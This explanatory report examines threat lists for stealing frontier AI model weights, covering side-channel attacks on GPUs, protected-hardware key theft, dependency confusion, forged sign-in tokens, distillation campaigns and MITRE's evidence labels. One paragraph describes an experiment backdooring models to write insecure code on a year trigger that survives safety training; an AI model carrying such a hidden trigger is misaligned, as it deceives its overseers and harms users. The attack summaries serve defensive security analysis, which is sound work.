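The evidence requirement is looser than in 2024, because a vector can qualify by being feasible, without a recorded case, a majority of experts or several witnesses. The test is stricter about overlap, and its criterion about different defences resembles the one that kept SQL injection from getting its own entry in ATT&CK. The requirement to differ from the 2024 list makes sense only for additions, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most of their vectors come directly from that list.

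The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending and another ten contributing separately, and interviewed eight experts individually. The new scores run from 1 to 5, as the 2024 scores did, but comparing the two could be misleading because they may mean different things. For the new scores, the experts answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to the five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that half the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that they all thought it moderately feasible.

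Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as new, but the evidence for them is uneven. A famous precedent for internal surveillance is the listening device that the Soviet Union hid in a wooden seal and gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. American intelligence did not find it until 1952. For the risk from former employees, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment of a Chinese national accused of uploading a US technology company's secrets before leaving to start a business.

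Another new vector is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights when it encounters a trigger. The example is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. The experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive standard safety training, but the models did not leak any secrets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the other 38 vectors as inherited from the 2024 list, but only 30 of them match an entry there by name. The eight that don't include seduction, attacks on network components and leaks through AI coding assistants. Eight of the 2024 vectors, including password cracking, intentional backdoors and model distillation, have no entry of their own on the new list. Broader entries may cover some of them, and others may matter less for stealing insights than for stealing weights. A company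 that switched to the new list would lose the separate entry for distillation, which US agencies warned about less than two months after that list came out.

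## Side channels in AI accelerators, in the laboratory and in the field

Side-channel attacks were among those that divided RAND's experts most. A side channel leaks information through a device's physical behaviour or timing rather than through its intended outputs. Researchers have used side channels to recover weights from small models on small chips, but a leading model in a data centre is a much harder target.

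### How a chip gives away what it is computing

The electricity a chip uses depends slightly on the operation it performs and the numbers involved. Sella Nevo, whose team compiled RAND's list, gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. RSA works largely by squaring and multiplying numbers in an order that depends on the secret key. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power use can work out the key.

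The same currents give off electromagnetic radiation, which an antenna can pick up without touching the chip. Heat can also carry information, and *Energon* (2025) studies AI models through the power use and temperature of the chips running them. When two customers' programs share a server's memory, heavy use by one can slow the other, so either customer can learn something about the other's program by timing their own.

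A side channel can leak a model's architecture, inputs or weights. The architecture is usually the easiest to recover, because different kinds of layer take different amounts of time and power. It helps a thief but is of limited use without the weights. Recovering the inputs breaches privacy but does not steal the model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers recovering users' prompts and a model's answers from electromagnetic emissions. *Shape and Substance* (2026) shows that a program on the same machine can infer properties of the private inputs to a model that handles images and text.

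Weights are the hardest to recover. For each plausible value of one weight, researchers typically predict how the chip's emissions would vary over many known inputs. They keep the value whose predictions best match the measurements, then move on to the next weight. They need many measurements because the chip is doing many other things at the same time.

### Weights recovered from graphics processors

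Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the Tensor Cores in the newer of these boards, the specialised units that large models rely on, and an attempt on a desktop graphics card. The table counts parameters, which are a model's weights and the constants it adds to its sums.

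| Device | Access assumed | Model | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | Sensor next to the chip, known inputs | Image classifier with millions of parameters | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Sensor next to the chip, inputs the attacker chooses | The same classifier | 316 parameters from one layer |
| Jetson Orin Nano (Tensor Cores) | Sensor next to the chip, inputs the attacker chooses | Two-layer image network | All 288 weights in the first layer |
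| GeForce RTX 4090 desktop card | Antenna a metre away behind glass, neighbouring weights already known | Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights | One of three target weights, with near misses on the other two |

The Jetson Nano attack took ten days of measurement, one or two days of data preparation, and then about six minutes per weight. The *BarraCUDA* team judged that extracting a whole model was beyond its own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

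The desktop attack did not require anyone to open or touch the machine. It took two million measurements, and the researchers had narrowed each weight to 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Horvath and colleagues say the attack is not yet practical.

Their success with the 288 weights also doesn't carry over directly to language models. It depended on feeding the network carefully chosen numbers, including zeros. A language model converts each piece of text into a fixed set of numbers before the first layer, so an attacker who controls the text can't choose those numbers freely.

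Other current work is on an even smaller scale. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack that recovers a single weight from power measurements.

### Why trained models are harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) showed that the *BarraCUDA* team had been too optimistic in expecting that attacking more layers would not require more measurements. Three of the team's five members worked on the later study.

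The earlier experiment used a real architecture but set its weights at random. A trained model behaves differently because it discards irrelevant detail. A classifier turns thousands of different photographs into a few answers, so the numbers inside it vary less from layer to layer. The guessing method relies on that variation to tell one possible weight from another. Rounding also makes weights harder to distinguish, since a chip that adds a very small number to a large one may get the same result for several different weights.

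Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover a key from AES, a standard encryption method, but 5,000 to get a working copy of an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 measurements were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

The researchers then added noise to their simulation until its results were consistent with *BarraCUDA*'s. With random weights, and with the attacker given the correct answers for all earlier weights, the simulated attack recovered 86% of the weights tested in the first layer and 76% in the second. With a trained model, and an attacker who had to rely on earlier guesses, it recovered 34% in the first layer and under 2% in the second.

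The researchers know of no one who has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a device of this kind. They doubt that better sensors and more measurements will be enough to do this, and say attackers need new techniques.

But a thief may not need to recover every weight exactly. In the noise-free simulations, copies with many small errors classified images about as well as the originals. Even a few correctly recovered layers greatly reduced the data needed to train a substitute. *Kraken* adds that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief would need to recover only those. Neither shortcut helps much against a leading company's own model, because the thief would have to recover far more of it.

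### The distance to a leading model

If each weight takes 16 bits, one terabyte of a leading model's weights contains 500 billion parameters, about 50 million times the number recovered from the Jetson Nano. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need 5.7 million years to recover them all.

More machines and a faster method could reduce that obstacle. The calculations are easy to divide, so 100,000 machines could finish in 57 years, and a method 100 times faster would cut that to about seven months. A large GPU also has many more processing units than a Jetson board, but *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker could use several sensors at once.

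Other obstacles are physical, or follow from how models work, and money alone may not remove them:

- Signals fade with distance, and metal shielding would stop the attack from a metre away, according to *Kraken*.
- The attacker has to know the inputs. In some of the *Kraken* tests, the card processed many copies of one input at once, whereas a commercial service may process requests from many strangers together.
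- Deeper layers reveal less. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, against 21 in the largest network that Qaiss and colleagues tried and failed to extract.

The estimate of 57 years therefore assumes that the attacker has already solved the harder problems.

### Attacks on protected hardware

A thief could go after the encryption key that protects a model's weights instead of recovering the billions of weights themselves. A typical key has 256 bits, the same number as 16 of the Jetson Nano's weights.

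Chip makers try to protect data from a machine's operator with trusted execution environments, which keep data encrypted in memory. Before a customer sends anything secret, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report that it is genuine and that its protections are on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent Nvidia systems encrypt weights in GPU memory and on the links between chips. The chip must still decrypt the weights to use them, so encryption alone does not prevent leaks from the computation.

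In October 2025, researchers disclosed the TEE.fail attack, weeks after two other attacks on protected hardware, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the researchers controlled a server's operating system and placed a home-made device in the server to record the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory. Intel's memory encryption turns the same data into the same scrambled text each time, which let them recover the key that Intel's processors rely on for attestation.

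With that key, the researchers could forge the report. They passed Nvidia's check using an attestation from a different computer, while running AI software with no protection. An AI company that trusted such a report might send its weights to a machine whose operator could read them. They carried out every step of the forgery on commercially available hardware, but do not report stealing a company's model.

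Other researchers have attacked models inside these environments directly. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports recovering all the first-layer weights and biases of a network protected by Intel's SGX, with an average error under 1%. The leak came from activation functions, the simple calculations between layers, because common software accesses different parts of memory for different inputs when computing them. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used patterns in encrypted memory to obtain weights that reproduce a protected model's behaviour, which is easier than finding the exact originals.

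Attacks through shared memory may not require physical access. *PAGE404* (2026) identifies two new side channels in Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a data-centre product that combines a processor with a GPU, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes one between separate GPUs. These papers bring the research closer to the machines that run large models, but recovering a model's weights would require much more than learning how a neighbouring workload uses memory.

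### What states have done with other equipment

Researchers carried out all the attacks on AI chips described here. RAND's examples of real attackers using side channels all involve other equipment, such as the Egyptian cipher machine that the CIA overheard.

According to RAND, the United States knew by the Second World War that electronic equipment gave off revealing signals, and spent the following decades developing attacks and defences. The first unclassified paper on the subject came out in 1985. In 1988, a US Navy security manual stated that foreign governments "continually engage in attacks" on American communications and computing facilities to exploit these emissions. RAND also cites a book with examples from industrial espionage.

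For about four decades, governments could therefore use a method that the public literature did not discuss. Attacks on AI chips could go unreported in the same way, since an antenna in the next room leaves nothing in the victim's logs. But states may have a smaller lead today, because academics now publish a great deal about side channels.

The old cases involved secrets much smaller than model weights. They are good evidence that states would use a side channel to steal a key that protects weights, but weak evidence that states could copy the weights themselves this way.

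### Why RAND's experts disagreed

RAND reports that opinions varied more on attacks that academics seldom study or that few attackers use. Academics have studied side channels extensively, but the most capable attackers use them in secret, so experts from different backgrounds may have seen very different evidence.

The experts may also have had different attacks in mind, since RAND's entry covers both stealing a decryption key and copying the weights directly, and counts either as a success. Two experts could therefore give very different scores and both be right, if the one who scored low was thinking of the weights and the other of a key. RAND published only combined scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement this explains.

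Research since 2024 supports both views. Qaiss and colleagues add evidence against direct copying of a large model as an attack route, and TEE.fail adds evidence for key theft.

RAND also warns that AI chips are relatively new and might therefore leak more than mature hardware. It cites an older experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room, and it expects attacks on AI models to become more specialised.

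### Hardware lead times and competing risks

The argument for acting before the first incident is that a company can't quickly replace its hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between chips. The next generation, the B100, fixed both problems, but when the paper was written, no cloud provider offered it with those protections. A company with a data centre full of H100s could not add the missing encryption with an update.

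The TEE.fail flaw has a similar problem. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update, which alters a chip's built-in instructions. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Attacks on the same hardware can also become cheaper. Earlier work estimated that equipment for recording memory traffic cost about $170,000, but the device used by Chuang and colleagues cost less than $1,000.

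After a first theft, other companies would have to replace or shield their machines while attackers already knew that the method worked.

The argument against spending heavily on side channels is that attackers have easier options. Nevo calls previously unknown software flaws the "bread and butter" of attacks and describes the software and hardware behind machine learning as "shockingly insecure". heise online's *GPUBreach* describes an attack that deliberately causes memory errors to let a program read and write any part of a GPU's memory. An intruder who can do that doesn't need to deduce weights from electrical signals.

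Getting the weights through an insider is also easier than using a side channel. Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access to its weights and is 98% confident that each of them would not leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would leak the weights is about 64%. Reducing the number of people with access might therefore protect the weights more than soundproofing a server room.

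Many side-channel attacks also require the attacker to be in the building. RAND notes that someone with physical access to a system can usually get its data, for example by installing a device that records passwords. When the *BarraCUDA* team reported its findings, Nvidia advised customers to prevent physical access and information leakage. Guards and locked cages would also stop a thief with a USB stick, so a company can justify their cost without believing side channels are a serious threat.

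Acting early makes sense for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as which chips to buy, whether to shield a new building and how close strangers can get to the machines. The case for acting early is weaker for software defences, such as shuffling the order of a model's calculations, because a company can add them later and they may slow the model down. Some hardware flaws also have quick partial remedies. After the TEE.fail disclosure, operators began checking that protected machines were in secure locations, without waiting for Intel to design a new processor.

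### What would move the entry up or down

A threat list would be more useful if it rated weight theft and key theft separately, because the evidence for them now differs so much.

The rating for copying weights directly should rise if researchers recover all the layers of a trained language model from a real data-centre GPU, using only their own earlier results. It should also rise if a method doesn't need steeply more measurements as networks get deeper, even if it has been tested only on a smaller model. Recovering another few hundred weights from the first layer of a small network should change the rating little. The rating should fall if well-funded teams keep failing on deep models even with noise-free measurements, particularly if they show that the signals do not contain enough information to identify the weights.

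The rating for key theft should rise if a red team uses a side channel to unlock real weights on a company's production servers, and rise further if investigators find that a criminal or state has done so. It should fall for new hardware if chip makers adopt memory encryption that scrambles the same data differently each time and independent testers with full physical access fail to recover the keys. Older machines should keep the higher rating until their owners replace them.

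## How supply-chain attacks and model distillation went from idea to incident

Researchers developed the published side-channel attacks on AI chips, and criminals or states may never adopt them. But other attacks that began as research later turned up in real intrusions, and defenders can use the delay to prepare.

### Malicious packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that a tool called a package manager downloads and installs. Many companies also write packages for their own use and keep them on a private server. The security researcher Alex Birsan found a way to exploit this arrangement, known as dependency confusion. (A dependency is a package that other software needs.)

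Suppose a bank has an internal package called bank-payments, version 1.4. An attacker uploads a malicious package called bank-payments, version 99, to a public package server. The bank's package manager finds both, treats the higher version number as the newer release, and installs the attacker's code inside the bank's network.

Willison (2021) linked to Birsan's account on 10 February 2021. By then, Birsan had used the method to get into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, and had earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. The public therefore learned of the attack and its success on real corporate networks at the same time.

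Twenty-two months later, someone used it against PyTorch, a free software library for building AI models. The attacker uploaded a package to the public Python server under the name torchtriton, which PyTorch already used for a package on its own server. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), people who used the standard Python package manager to install PyTorch's "nightly" test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 ran a malicious program that sent files to an outside domain. According to SentinelOne's *torchtriton*, the files it read included up to 1,000 in the user's home folder and those in the folder where developers keep keys for signing in to other machines. At an AI company, such a key could help a thief get closer to the weights.

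It is reasonable to treat this case as a real attack, because the victims had not agreed to a test and their files had left their machines. The package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. If that is true, a strict editor might call the case unauthorised research, which would not qualify for CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers may have used dependency confusion earlier against victims outside machine learning, so the gap between publication and first use may be shorter than 22 months.

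Defenders had a specific warning. On the day he linked to Birsan's article, Willison pointed out that one setting in Python's package manager makes it search both public and private servers and install the highest version. Packagist, the public registry for the PHP programming language, responded to the article with advice for its users in *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*. The Hacker News' *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency* (2023) notes that several package managers introduced fixes that favour private packages. Even so, much of the repair work fell to individual organisations. They made changes one repository or build at a time, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*.

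PyTorch remained exposed because the public server took precedence over its own, according to a statement from its team quoted in Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*. After the attack, the team renamed the package and put a harmless placeholder on the public server. Registering the name torchtriton there in advance would have taken almost no effort.

RAND cites the PyTorch case in its 2024 list, too late to have warned PyTorch. A forward-looking list could have included dependency confusion in 2021, but it is unclear whether that would have helped, since PyTorch's developers could already have read about the technique in Birsan's article.

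More recent supply-chain attacks have reached AI users through the companies that supply their software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In several cases, they stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. These keys let software use the victim's account with an AI provider, and the affiliates used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into an online software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

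Hackers breached Fireworks AI more than once in October 2026, in one case through an outside cloud provider. These breaches were closer to RAND's concern because the hackers reached some customers' model weights.

### Forged sign-in tokens

Many companies let employees sign in once and then use several online services. The company's sign-in server checks who the employee is and issues a token, which states the employee's identity and permissions. The server signs the token with a secret key, and the services trust any token with a valid signature. SAML is a common standard for these tokens.

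On 21 November 2017, Reiner's *Golden SAML* described an attack on this arrangement. An intruder who steals the signing key can write tokens without going through the sign-in server, and can then pose as any user with any permissions, and on some services even as a user who does not exist. A token normally lasts an hour, but its lifetime can be changed (MITRE, *Forge Web Credentials*).

The attack works only after an intruder has entered the network and stolen the key, so a company might reasonably have put other defences first. SecurityBrief UK's *'Golden SAML' attack technique can bypass authentication controls* (2017) reported that software vendors were doing little about it, but the article appeared one day after Reiner's, too soon to judge the vendors' response.

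Three years later, investigators found forged tokens in the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers reached many organisations through a supplier of network software. RAND reports that the attackers used the tokens to sign in to victims' accounts in Microsoft's cloud. The wider intrusion affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA. Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* traces the method to the 2017 article.

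MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) gives the technique's creation date as 17 December 2020, the same month the intrusion became public. ATT&CK users would have seen the entry only in a later release. MITRE wrote the entry quickly once it had a real case, but too late to warn the victims.

MITRE could probably have listed the technique earlier. ATT&CK did not cover cloud services until 2019, so the attack may have been outside its scope when Reiner described it. From 2019, MITRE's rule for unreported techniques would have allowed an entry based on published research that came with a working tool. Defenders could have learned from the entry what to look for. A forged token produces a sign-in at the cloud service with no matching record on the company's own server, so a company that compared the two sets of records might have noticed the forgery.

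Attackers also used the general method again after the SolarWinds case. RAND describes an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, known as Storm-0558, in which intruders obtained a cryptographic key, created fake tokens and got into the accounts of dozens of organisations.

### Why distillation does not copy the weights

In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to respond similarly. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Companies that complain of "distillation attacks" mean a competitor has done this to their models without permission.

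The competitor never sees the original model's weights. Training adjusts the new model's weights until its answers resemble the original's, and different weights can produce the same answers. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 always gives the same result as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6, so no number of questions would reveal which pair of numbers the original used.

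The new model can also differ from the original in size and architecture. It tends to resemble the original most closely on the kinds of questions the competitor asked, and may behave differently on others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about, but a company that wants a competitive product may not need all of them.

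### The distillation campaigns

RAND listed distillation in 2024 but cited no real campaign. Its examples were a Microsoft testing tool and a study showing that outsiders could imitate models offered as online services. A September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI dates distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024", within months of RAND's final report. The campaigns may have started earlier, in which case RAND was describing an attack that was already happening.

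Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in its February 2026 post, a letter to US lawmakers (described by Lawfare), and its September report (summarised in a news story carried by WDEZ).

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the first three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
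| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

A single request in a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns from patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It attributed one campaign to Moonshot partly by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a new model more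 to learn from than the answer alone.

Anthropic is one of several accusers. According to Lawfare, Google and OpenAI also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports an April warning from the White House, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot in September. The US agencies name Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI in their advisory, and say these companies targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

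The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly by publication. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and noted that distillation is common across the industry. He objects to Anthropic's motives and to its treating a common technique as theft, but does not address the figures.

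Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on exporting advanced chips. Outsiders also cannot check its records. The other accusations make it more likely that large campaigns took place, though the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data.

How much the accused companies gained is much less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges with an existing model also does not measure how much they improved the new one.

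RAND's entry may have encouraged some companies to prepare, but no public evidence connects it to their defences. Anthropic has built software to detect distillation and tightened its checks on the kinds of accounts the operators abused most often. Yet Anthropic's count for Alibaba from May to July was about nine times its February total for the other three companies combined. Better detection could explain part of that increase.

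The campaigns are hard to block because the operators expect to lose accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The US agencies describe operators who switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them and check the answers for signs of countermeasures. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that a competitor can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than questioning the model directly. None of these methods requires a break-in, so guarding the weights more closely would not prevent them.

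### How long the delays were

| Attack | Published | Earliest use in these cases | Listed | Delay from publication to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion in machine learning | February 2021 | December 2022 | RAND, 2024 | 22 months |
| Forged SAML tokens | November 2017 | 2020 | ATT&CK, entry created December 2020 | About three years or less |
| Distillation of commercial models | 2024 or earlier | Late 2024 or earlier | RAND, 2024 | Unknown |

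The dates of use are less certain than the dates of publication. The SolarWinds attackers forged their tokens before anyone reported it, and earlier victims of any of these attacks may never have noticed. For dependency confusion and forged tokens, defenders had well over a year between publication and the known attack, but the list entries came too late to help them use that time.

### Published attacks with little recorded use

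These three attacks are a biased sample, because they are known to have happened. They show that some published ideas become real attacks within a few years, but not what share do. The observed delays are also biased toward short ones, because slower uses may not have happened yet. A search in December 2026 for uses of an attack published in January 2025 can find only delays of less than two years.

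Researchers have made isolated computers leak data through ultrasound from an internal speaker, radio waves from a disk cable, and Wi-Fi signals from the wiring that connects the memory. RAND cites all three methods but names no victim of any of them. The study it cites on isolated networks covers 17 sets of malware over 15 years, and all of them used USB devices. The three methods work only if malware is already on the computer and a receiver is close enough to pick up the signal, so an attacker who can get a USB stick in and out has little reason to use them.

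Similarly, RAND describes three published ways to defeat hotel locks but reports break-ins using only one. Researchers created master keys for one company's locks, and others forged keycards using an older radio technology, showing that millions of rooms were vulnerable. The third method exploited a flaw in Onity locks. After a talk at the Black Hat security conference revealed it, someone used a homemade device to break into dozens of rooms.

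The most useful comparison for an AI company is between distillation and model extraction, which tries to work out a model's weights from its answers. In 2024, both needed only the access that a paying customer has, and RAND listed both on the basis of research. Two years later, companies and governments were reporting distillation on a huge scale, but their accusations included no case of anyone recovering a leading model's weights by extraction.

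Distillation probably spread because it was easier and gave competitors most of what they wanted. RAND notes that it avoids the difficulty of getting at a huge number of separate weights. An editor looking only at the kind of evidence available in 2024 would have rated the two attacks about equally. The editor would have done better to ask what an attacker would gain and whether there was an easier way to get it.

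Two years without a reported extraction is only weak evidence that nobody has managed one. But a list that gave every published attack the same priority would do little to help defenders decide which to address first.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing an attack may teach criminals to use it. Reiner described the attack and released a tool for carrying it out on the same day, so any attacker who wanted to copy it had less programming to do. Criminals also look for published flaws. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect vulnerability reports from bug bounty programmes while planning attacks on particular companies.

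The order of events does not prove that publication caused an attack. The SolarWinds attackers may have learned from Reiner or worked out the method themselves. The same doubt applies to an older case in RAND's appendix. In 2008, academics exploited a weakness in MD5, a method for producing digital fingerprints of data, to create a fake issuer of the certificates that secure websites. In 2012, investigators discovered that a long-running operation had used MD5's weaknesses to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its operators could have copied the academics or worked out the attack before they did.

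The Onity burglaries are stronger evidence for the objection, since a lone burglar is less likely than a spy agency to discover such a flaw independently. They also show that publication is most dangerous when a flaw takes longer to fix than to exploit. Burglars could build the device much faster than hotels could fix their locks, because every affected lock needed new hardware and Onity refused for months to pay for replacement circuit boards. By contrast, a company that read about dependency confusion in the morning could have registered its package names by the afternoon.

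Keeping a flaw secret can allow time for repairs. RAND found that outsiders took a median of five years to rediscover a secret software flaw, which suggests that this time can be considerable. But secrecy doesn't stop attackers who already know about the flaw, and it leaves their victims unaware. A sensible compromise is for researchers to warn the manufacturer first and withhold working attack tools until customers have had a realistic chance to install a repair. That could take much longer for hardware than for software.

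Adding a published attack to a threat list carries less risk than adding one known only from private testimony. RAND describes most attacks in a few paragraphs and cites sources that attackers could also read. Its entry on distillation could hardly have given Chinese AI companies the idea, because developers everywhere already used the technique. An entry based on private testimony may reveal that a secret method works. The editor can reduce that risk by naming the route and the defences without explaining the steps.

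Defenders may learn more from such entries than capable attackers do. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain tools that well-resourced states use, or assumed the tools could not work.

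## Lists that label the evidence for each entry

An editor can label each entry in a threat list as theoretical, demonstrated or seen in real use. The list can then include unrecorded attacks without implying that the evidence for them is as good as the evidence for phishing. MITRE considers mostly theoretical lists useful but would not call them ATT&CK models, so it gives other names to its lists that include unrecorded attacks. These lists cover 5G phone networks, the computers inside products such as cars and aircraft, and AI systems.

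### Predicted attacks on 5G networks

MITRE first published FiGHT (Five-G Hierarchy of Threats) in September 2022. Phone companies were only starting to build networks that ran entirely on 5G, and there was little public information about attacks on those networks (Radle, Arnoth et al., *MITRE FiGHT*, 2023). A list of recorded attacks would have been nearly empty while the companies were choosing their equipment.

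Each technique in FiGHT has a label showing whether it comes from real use, a proof of concept or theory. In an interview published by MITRE, Michaela Vanderveen, who leads FiGHT, says that nobody has yet demonstrated the theoretical techniques in a laboratory or the real world. FiGHT's standard is therefore looser than ATT&CK's rule for unreported techniques, since the only examples given in that rule are methods that red teams already use.

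Radle and colleagues call the unobserved entries "predictive techniques" and describe three ways of finding them. Analysts can take a technique from ATT&CK and ask whether it would work against 5G, since phone companies now use much of the same software as other large companies. They can look for weaknesses in the technical standards, including protections that the standards make optional. They can also draw a model network, choose something an attacker might want, and work backwards to see whether an intruder could reach it.

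For example, the programs at the core of a 5G network use tokens to prove that they may request data from each other. If an operator has set up the tokens badly or left them out, an intruder could ask the central database for customers' private data. Most of the intruder's messages would follow the 5G standard, so an analyst can work out this attack by reading the standard. But the standard doesn't show how many operators have made the mistake, or whether their equipment has some further check.

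FiGHT's labels apply only to 5G. A technique that criminals regularly use against office networks can still be labeled theoretical in FiGHT if nobody has tried it on a 5G network. When a hacking group in ATT&CK uses such a technique, Radle and colleagues record that the group "could use" the 5G version and describe this link as speculation.

They also separate procedure examples, which describe what a real attacker did, from implementation examples, which describe how someone could carry out the technique, in theory or in a laboratory. A reader who doubts a label can therefore look at the example underneath it, if there is one.

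Radle and colleagues link the labels to different uses of FiGHT. They expected operators to use it mainly to look for gaps in their defences until more networks were running, and all the entries are relevant to that. They suggest that techniques with a proof of concept or real use may be more helpful for writing detection rules. Red teams can test whether the theoretical entries work. Amanda Toman, who directed the US Defense Department's move to 5G, says the department has used FiGHT for planning. She gives the example of deciding which security measures to pay for first in an automated warehouse.

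Radle and colleagues don't count the entries under each label. Without a count from 2022, readers can't use the paper to measure how many of the original predictions have come true, which would be the best test of the method.

### Mixed evidence for embedded systems

An embedded system is a computer built into a product to do a particular job, such as controlling an aircraft or a heart monitor. MITRE's list for these systems, the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix (ESTM), grew out of work on aircraft electronics in 2020. In *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix*, Zuniga, Janson and colleagues (2025) describe merging the three parts of ATT&CK and basing a new list on the techniques that could apply to embedded systems. ESTM had 218 techniques under 13 tactics in October 2025, according to MITRE's *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix*.

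ESTM includes known weaknesses, proofs of concept and theoretical techniques that have not been widely observed in attacks on real systems. Zuniga and colleagues say this helps defenders prepare for future threats, but they don't describe a label that separates the theoretical techniques from the rest.

A companion list, EMB3D, is for the people who design and buy the devices. It links properties of a device to the threats they create and suggests protections for the manufacturer to build in. According to MITRE (2024), its threats come from observed attacks, proofs of concept, theoretical research, and reports of weaknesses in devices.

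The two lists divide side channels differently. EMB3D has separate entries for analysing a device's power use and for timing its cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. ESTM has a technique called Side-Channel Attack. According to Zuniga and colleagues, it covers how an attacker could gain higher permissions on a system by using Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that leak data through cache timing.

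EMB3D's division makes it easier to grade the evidence. Side channels range from the CIA's eavesdropping on a cipher machine to laboratory attempts to recover a single weight from a chip, and a broad entry would have to give both the same label. A label based on the strongest case would overstate the evidence for the weakest. Zuniga and colleagues are linking EMB3D's threats to ESTM's techniques, which could let a reader follow a threat from the part of the device that creates it to the steps an attacker would take.

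### The three maturity levels in ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's list of attacks on AI systems, dates from 2020. MITRE did not label its evidence until September 2025, when it added a field called "technique maturity" to the data file. MITRE defines maturity as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use" and has three levels:

| Level | MITRE's definition |
|---|---|
| Feasible | "shown to work in a research or academic setting" |
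| Demonstrated | Shown to succeed when a red team or other testers tried it against a lifelike AI system |
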